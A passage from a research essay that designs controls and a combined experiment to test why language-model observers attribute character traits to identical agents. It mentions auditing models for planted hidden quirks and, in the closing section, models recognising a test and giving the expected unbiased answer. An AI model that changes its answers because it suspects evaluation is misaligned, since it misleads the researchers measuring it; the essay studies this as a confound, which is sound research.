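| Say that the agents are identical | Little change | Little change while the scene has several characters | Reported differences disappear |
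| Plant a real difference | Little change | Little change | More reports, naming the right agent |
| Remove memory | Reputations remain | Characters remain but change from game to game | Lasting descriptions of individuals disappear |
| Recast a conversation as a bare log | Little change if the names stay | Far fewer traits | Little change |
| Compare a model before and after post-training | Present before | Appears or grows afterwards | Present before |
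| Alter the training text | Descriptions change with the text | Change only if the text alters the part | Little change when the log is clear |

### Shuffling the names

Suppose two agents each make 40 choices between a safe payment and a gamble. Half of the observers read one log under the name Alice and the other under Bob, and the rest read them with the names swapped. If both groups describe the same log as "cautious", the name did not produce the description. If both groups instead describe Alice that way, they did not get it from the choices, which counts against a general method for inferring traits from behavior. In a stricter version, the logs under both names contain the same 40 choices. Any reported difference must then come from the name or the order of the logs, so the experimenters would need to swap the order too.

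Familiar names complicate the test because an observer may be right to use Claude's reputation when the log is short. Repeating the test with invented names would show how much the reputation adds to the observer's description.

Cassel and colleagues came close to such a control when they swapped the names of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but they measured generosity instead of descriptions. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) removes names from the answers that models exchange in a debate, so that the models don't favour an answer because of who gave it. Numbers could also replace names, since they carried no stereotypes in Guo and Xu's office, unlike the demographic profiles.

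Shuffling can also supply a baseline for existing data. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) looks for features of test questions that go with a model's errors. To count false findings, it keeps the features fixed and shuffles the errors 50,000 times, so any link it finds in the shuffled data must be false. Someone could do the same with Ellawela's Avalon notes by swapping notes between players who had the same role in the same game, then recounting the word "subtle". All four notes about a player would move together because they are not independent. If the shuffled counts for Alice were rarely as low as the real count, her role could not explain the low count, but her name, her place in the turn order or her actual play still could.

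### Changing the label

The experimenters can also keep the log the same and change how they describe the agents. They can tell some observers that the agents are copies of the observer, and others that they are instances of a different model, people or simple programs. If observers attribute as many traits to the programs as to the people, they describe a character even when the label doesn't suggest one. If the traits change to fit each label, inference from behaviour alone can't be the whole explanation.

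However, a sensible observer should let the label matter a little, because people differ from one another more than runs of the same program do. Long logs reduce this effect. After ten tasks, the Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) observers disagreed widely about the gap between two agents' success rates. If the agents succeeded on 900 and 700 of 1,000 tasks, the observers would estimate the gap at 0.20 and 0.18, respectively. If an observer's descriptions still depended heavily on the label after 1,000 tasks, reasonable caution about small samples would not explain it.

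Kim's guessing game used this design with numbers in place of descriptions. But the phrase "AI models like you" specifies both the kind of opponent and its similarity to the model reading it, so adding a prompt about "AI models unlike you" would help separate the two. *When Trust Collides* (2025) used a similar design with human participants, who played the prisoner's dilemma against a language model labeled as a person, a rule-based program or a language model.

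Source labels do not always affect models' judgements much. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had models rate their agreement with the same statements, attributed to a person, a language model or nobody. Attributing a statement to a language model moved the average rating by less than 1% in the four models with reported figures. Labels could still matter more when models describe an author's traits, because that is a different judgement from agreeing with a statement.

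### Saying that the agents are identical

If an observer keeps reporting differences after learning that the agents are identical, its method does not adjust to what it knows. It could still be using a general method with a fixed assumption that agents vary.

The wording should specify that both instances have the same weights, the same instructions and no memory of earlier rounds, because "both run on the same model" would still allow their contexts to differ.

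The sentence also hints at the desired answer, and a model may write "no difference" to comply. Asking it to bet on each agent's next move can reveal this. An observer that writes "no difference" but gives one agent a 68% chance of playing safe next and the other 52% still expects them to behave differently.

Long and Teplica told models that they were playing against themselves, and Kundu and colleagues told models how similar the other agent's decisions were to their own. Both studies measured cooperation, so they do not show whether such statements change how a model describes the other agent.

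### Planting a real difference

A planted difference is a real difference in behaviour that experimenters give one agent to test whether observers detect it. If observers report a difference equally often whether or not one was planted, they are not basing their reports on the agents' behaviour. If they report it much more often when it was planted, and name the right agent, writing and role play alone can't fully explain their reports.

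The simplest way to create a difference between copies is to give them different instructions. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave agents with the same weights a personality such as "Skeptical", a set of core beliefs and an area of expertise, then removed these one at a time. They measured how well the group answered questions, not whether the agents noticed one another's personalities. An agent told to be sceptical may say so, which would let the observer copy the word, but showing the observer only the agents' choices avoids this.

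When the models differ, experimenters can swap one for another. In a game about contributing to a shared pool in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Claude cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. Scripted agents allow finer control. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses opponents graded from "easy" to "super hard", and the harder ones follow rules that depend on more of the earlier moves.

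A small difference may be undetectable. *Measurement Under Selection* planted a true effect in simulated data, and the gap in error rates had to reach 36 to 47 percentage points, depending on the dataset, before its method confirmed the effect about 80% of the time.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared cases where two groups differed with cases where they did not. Models read about two animal communities and chose a teammate from one. One community had 18 good actions out of 26 and the other had 9 out of 13, which is the same proportion. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, while nine models chose it 15% on average.

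The forced choice makes this illusion look stronger than it is. An observer that starts with no idea of either community's rate of good actions, a Beta(1, 1) prior, would estimate 0.68 for the larger community and 0.67 for the smaller. That tiny difference would be reason enough to choose the larger one every time. This prior can't explain why four models still usually chose the larger community when its record was slightly worse, at 16 good actions out of 24 against 9 out of 13. A stronger initial expectation that about half of all actions are good could explain that too.

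The same four models did respond to a real difference. When one community had 9 good actions out of 13 and the other had 7 out of 13, the models chose the better community 61% to 80% of the time. But Mai and colleagues discarded answers that made no choice, so their results show which community a model chose when it made a choice, not how readily it detects a difference.

Tests for hidden behaviour in models have a similar gap. *AuditBench* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the investigating model "There IS a planted quirk", so it cannot measure false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes an ordinary Llama 70B with no quirk and lets the auditor answer that there is none. The auditor answered correctly only 49% of the time under one system prompt and 53% under another. Its main mistake was to report a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would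 fit most models. An observer who calls one copy "careful" may be making the same mistake, presenting a trait that all the copies share as if it belonged to one.

### Removing memory

In a repeated game, experimenters can delete the players' notes after every round. If models still describe a player named Alice as having the same character each time, her name or turn position must be producing it. If every round has a cautious player and a reckless one, but different players fill those roles, role play is the better explanation. If models use a general method to describe players, only descriptions based on the current round would remain.

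Deleting notes also makes the context shorter, which can change a model's answers for unrelated reasons. Li and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by adding neutral filler to keep the total length fixed when they changed the number of agents. Notes also contain both evidence and labels. To separate their effects, one group of players should keep the record of past votes without the trait words, and another should keep the trait words without the votes.

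Ellawela compared games with and without memory only by which side won. The evil side won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without it.

### Recasting a conversation as a bare log

One control is to show the observing model the same choices either as a conversation between players or as log lines such as "run 12, process 3, option A". If the model still describes a process in the log as cautious, that is evidence against the role-play explanation.

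A real conversation contains tone and wording that a log leaves out, so a model may attribute traits to the players because of this extra evidence rather than the conversational frame. The experimenters could avoid this by generating the conversation from the log, with every player announcing its choices in the same fixed sentence.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) used this kind of control to study peer pressure. Six small open models answered questions, read six lines asserting the same wrong answer, and answered again. When the lines came from numbered people, the models abandoned 57.4% of their correct answers. They abandoned 66.5% when the lines had no speaker and 67.7% when the lines appeared in a corrupted log. Attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised the rate to 79.4%. When the models were only asked to double-check, they abandoned 10.3% of their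 correct answers.

Most of what looked like social conformity therefore occurred even without a speaker. Hu and Qu recommend first measuring the effect without a speaker, then counting only the increase when a speaker is present as social. Researchers could similarly use the traits an observer finds in a bare log as the baseline and attribute only the increase in a conversation to the frame.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) uses a related contrast, presenting a disagreement either as a user's rebuttal or as two answers side by side for the model to judge.

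### Comparing a model before and after post-training

If the pretrained model showed the habit as strongly as the post-trained model, that would be evidence against post-training as the source. We still could not tell whether the model was imitating human writing or applying a general method, because a model could learn to do either in pretraining.

The main difficulty in testing a pretrained model is that it continues text and may not answer questions. The experimenters would have to give it an unfinished document, such as an analyst's report, and an opening like "Agent 3 is" could easily lead it to name a trait. A fairer test would give the pretrained and post-trained models the same document and compare the probabilities of several complete endings, including one stating that the agents do not differ.

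Post-training also changes what models write about minds. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) studied three post-trained models by removing the direction in their activations associated with refusing harmful requests. After the removal, the models rated chatbots 4.39 out of 10 for how much mind they have, up from 2.41. The models' ratings for humans and their scores on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs did not change significantly. So a post-trained model might detect a difference between two agents without describing it as character, which is another reason to include bets.

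Removing a direction does not turn a model back into its pretrained version. The researchers examined a model that had only been pretrained, Llama 3 8B, only through its activations. Post-training moved the model's representation of attributing minds further from its representation of safe responses, but had no significant effect in a comparison using physical properties such as durability.

### Altering the training text

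Tice et al. and Kumar et al. changed what models expect by changing their training text, and the same approach could test whether this habit comes from human writing. Some copies of one model would be trained on stories that credit talent, and others on stories that credit circumstances. Both groups would then observe agents that do not differ. If both reported the same number of differences, that would be evidence against human writing as the source, provided the training had changed how the copies explained events in other stories.

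The agents must run on a separate, unaltered model, because the training could change how they behave, as it did in Blandfort and Pawar's study. A short period of extra training may also have less effect than pretraining on years of human writing, so finding no change would be weaker evidence than finding a clear change.

Choi and colleagues compared models released before and after an observer's training cutoff. This is a natural version of the control, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

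### An experiment that combines them

A feasible experiment could combine three of these controls. It would use pairs of agents that run on one open-weight model and choose 40 times between a safe payment and a gamble. In half of the logs, both agents would choose the safe payment 60% of the time. In the other half, private instructions would make one agent choose it 70% of the time and the other 50%, which keeps the average the same. The experimenters would adjust the payments and instructions until the agents had roughly these rates, then confirm the rates over several hundred extra choices.

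This difference is large enough to detect. An observer that always picked the agent with more safe choices in the log would be right about 97% of the time.

Each log would appear in eight versions, combining four labels (copies of the observer, instances of another model, people and simple programs) with two frames (a conversation and a bare log). Using 200 logs with the difference and 200 without gives 16 conditions and 3,200 cases. A fresh instance would read each case, so that no observer could carry an impression from one pair to the next. The experimenters would run the whole set with several observer models, including the model that the agents run on.

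The main question would be "Over the next 100 rounds, which agent will play safe more often?" Observers would choose either agent or "no difference", with the options listed in random order. Every observer would also read that about half of the pairs do not differ.

Letting observers answer that there is no difference can change the results substantially. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to explain the pattern in series of numbers. The models called random series random only 12.8% of the time, but this rose to 75.8% when the prompt said they could give that answer. They still explained nearly all the simple series correctly. Permission may not be enough for every model, though. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of comparisons between two chatbots' answers a tie, far fewer than human judges did. The experiment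 therefore needs logs without a difference, to measure how often each observer uses the option correctly.

One group of instances would write open-ended descriptions of the agents, and people who did not know the condition would check them for trait words. A separate group would place bets. *EpiAgent* (2026) prompts a model to predict its opponent's next move from the history and its belief about the opponent's type. A neutral version would leave out the type, since asking for it encourages the model to name a trait.

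For each agent, the observer would state a probability p that the next choice is safe and earn

1 − (x − p)²

where x is 1 if the agent plays safe and 0 if it gambles. An observer earns the most on average by stating what it really expects. The correct probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5 when there is a difference, and 0.6 for both agents when there isn't, so the experimenters can check the bets against the known rates without waiting for hundreds of outcomes.

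A trial run would be essential, because models miss some patterns that people find easy. In the rock-paper-scissors games of *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), human players beat two scripted opponents, while models on average finished 4.5 wins ahead of one and 6.4 wins behind the other.

### Sensitivity and readiness

As an invented example, suppose observers report a difference in 80% of the logs that have one and in 60% of the logs that don't. The 80% looks impressive on its own. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well an observer detects a difference from how ready it is to report one. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is

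d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Here z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ is 0.59. An observer that could not tell the two kinds of log apart would score 0.

Given 100 logs with a real difference and 100 without, this observer reports a difference in 140. It would have reported 120 if none of the logs had contained one, so the real differences added 20 reports. Most of its reports therefore reflect a readiness to see character whether or not a real difference exists. Another invented observer, with 50% hits and 10% false alarms, reports fewer of the real differences, but its d′ of 1.28 is more than twice the first observer's.

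With 200 logs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the first observer's d′ would run from about 0.32 to 0.85. The calculation assumes that the evidence varies equally in both kinds of log, which the experimenters could check by asking for confidence ratings. They should also count how often the observer names the right agent, because an observer can report a real difference but get it backwards.

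False alarms can be consistent with a general method, because luck alone will separate two identical agents by three or four safe choices on average, and an observer who expects agents to vary will attribute some of those gaps to character. If false alarms become more common as the gap grows, the observer is overinterpreting real evidence. If they are just as common when both agents made the same number of safe choices, they must have another cause.

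### Estimating each explanation's share

The three explanations can all be true at once. A model may have learned the word "cautious" and the expectation that agents differ from human writing, the conversation may make it natural to comment on someone's style, and the model may use a general method to pick out the agent with the most safe choices. The description would then depend on all three together, so no single explanation would be the correct one.

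The combined experiment instead estimates how much each change adds. These invented figures show how often an observer might report a difference, using two of the four labels:

| Label and frame | No difference | Planted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, bare log | 20% | 50% |
| Copies, bare log | 30% | 60% |
| Programs, conversation | 40% | 72% |
| Copies, conversation | 60% | 80% |

The reporting rate rises from 20% with none of the three features to 80% with all of them, but how much each one contributes depends on the order in which we add them. Planting a real difference adds 30 points if we do it first (20% to 50%) and 20 points if we do it last (60% to 80%). Averaged over all six possible orders, the real difference contributes 27 points, the conversation 22 and the label 11.

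The real difference measures how much the observer uses behaviour, the conversation measures the effect of the scene, and the label measures what the model associates with copies as opposed to programs. These three measures only roughly match the three explanations. For example, a model that learned from novels to see character everywhere would do so under every label, so the influence of human writing would be part of the 20 points. Repeating the experiment with observers trained on the altered stories would help estimate that part. A role-playing observer might also use the log to decide which instance to portray as cautious, which would increase the share attributed to the real difference.

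### What could still go wrong

Models may recognise the experiment as a test. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls cannot detect this, so some of the good behaviour they measured in the strongest models may have been a response to being tested. A model that suspected a test of bias could answer "no difference" and place equal bets regardless of what it would normally infer. Putting the question inside an ordinary task would make the model less likely to suspect a test. For instance, the observer could act as a manager deciding which agent should handle a customer's savings, with no mention of traits or differences. But this gives the observer an added role, so the experimenters would need to compare the results with those from the plain question.

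Outside researchers also cannot run the training controls on closed models such as GPT and Claude, because the developers do not publish the training text or release the pretrained versions. Researchers could still change the names, labels, frames and behaviour shown to these models. To study the effect of the training text, they would need open models such as OLMo, which may have learned to describe other agents differently.
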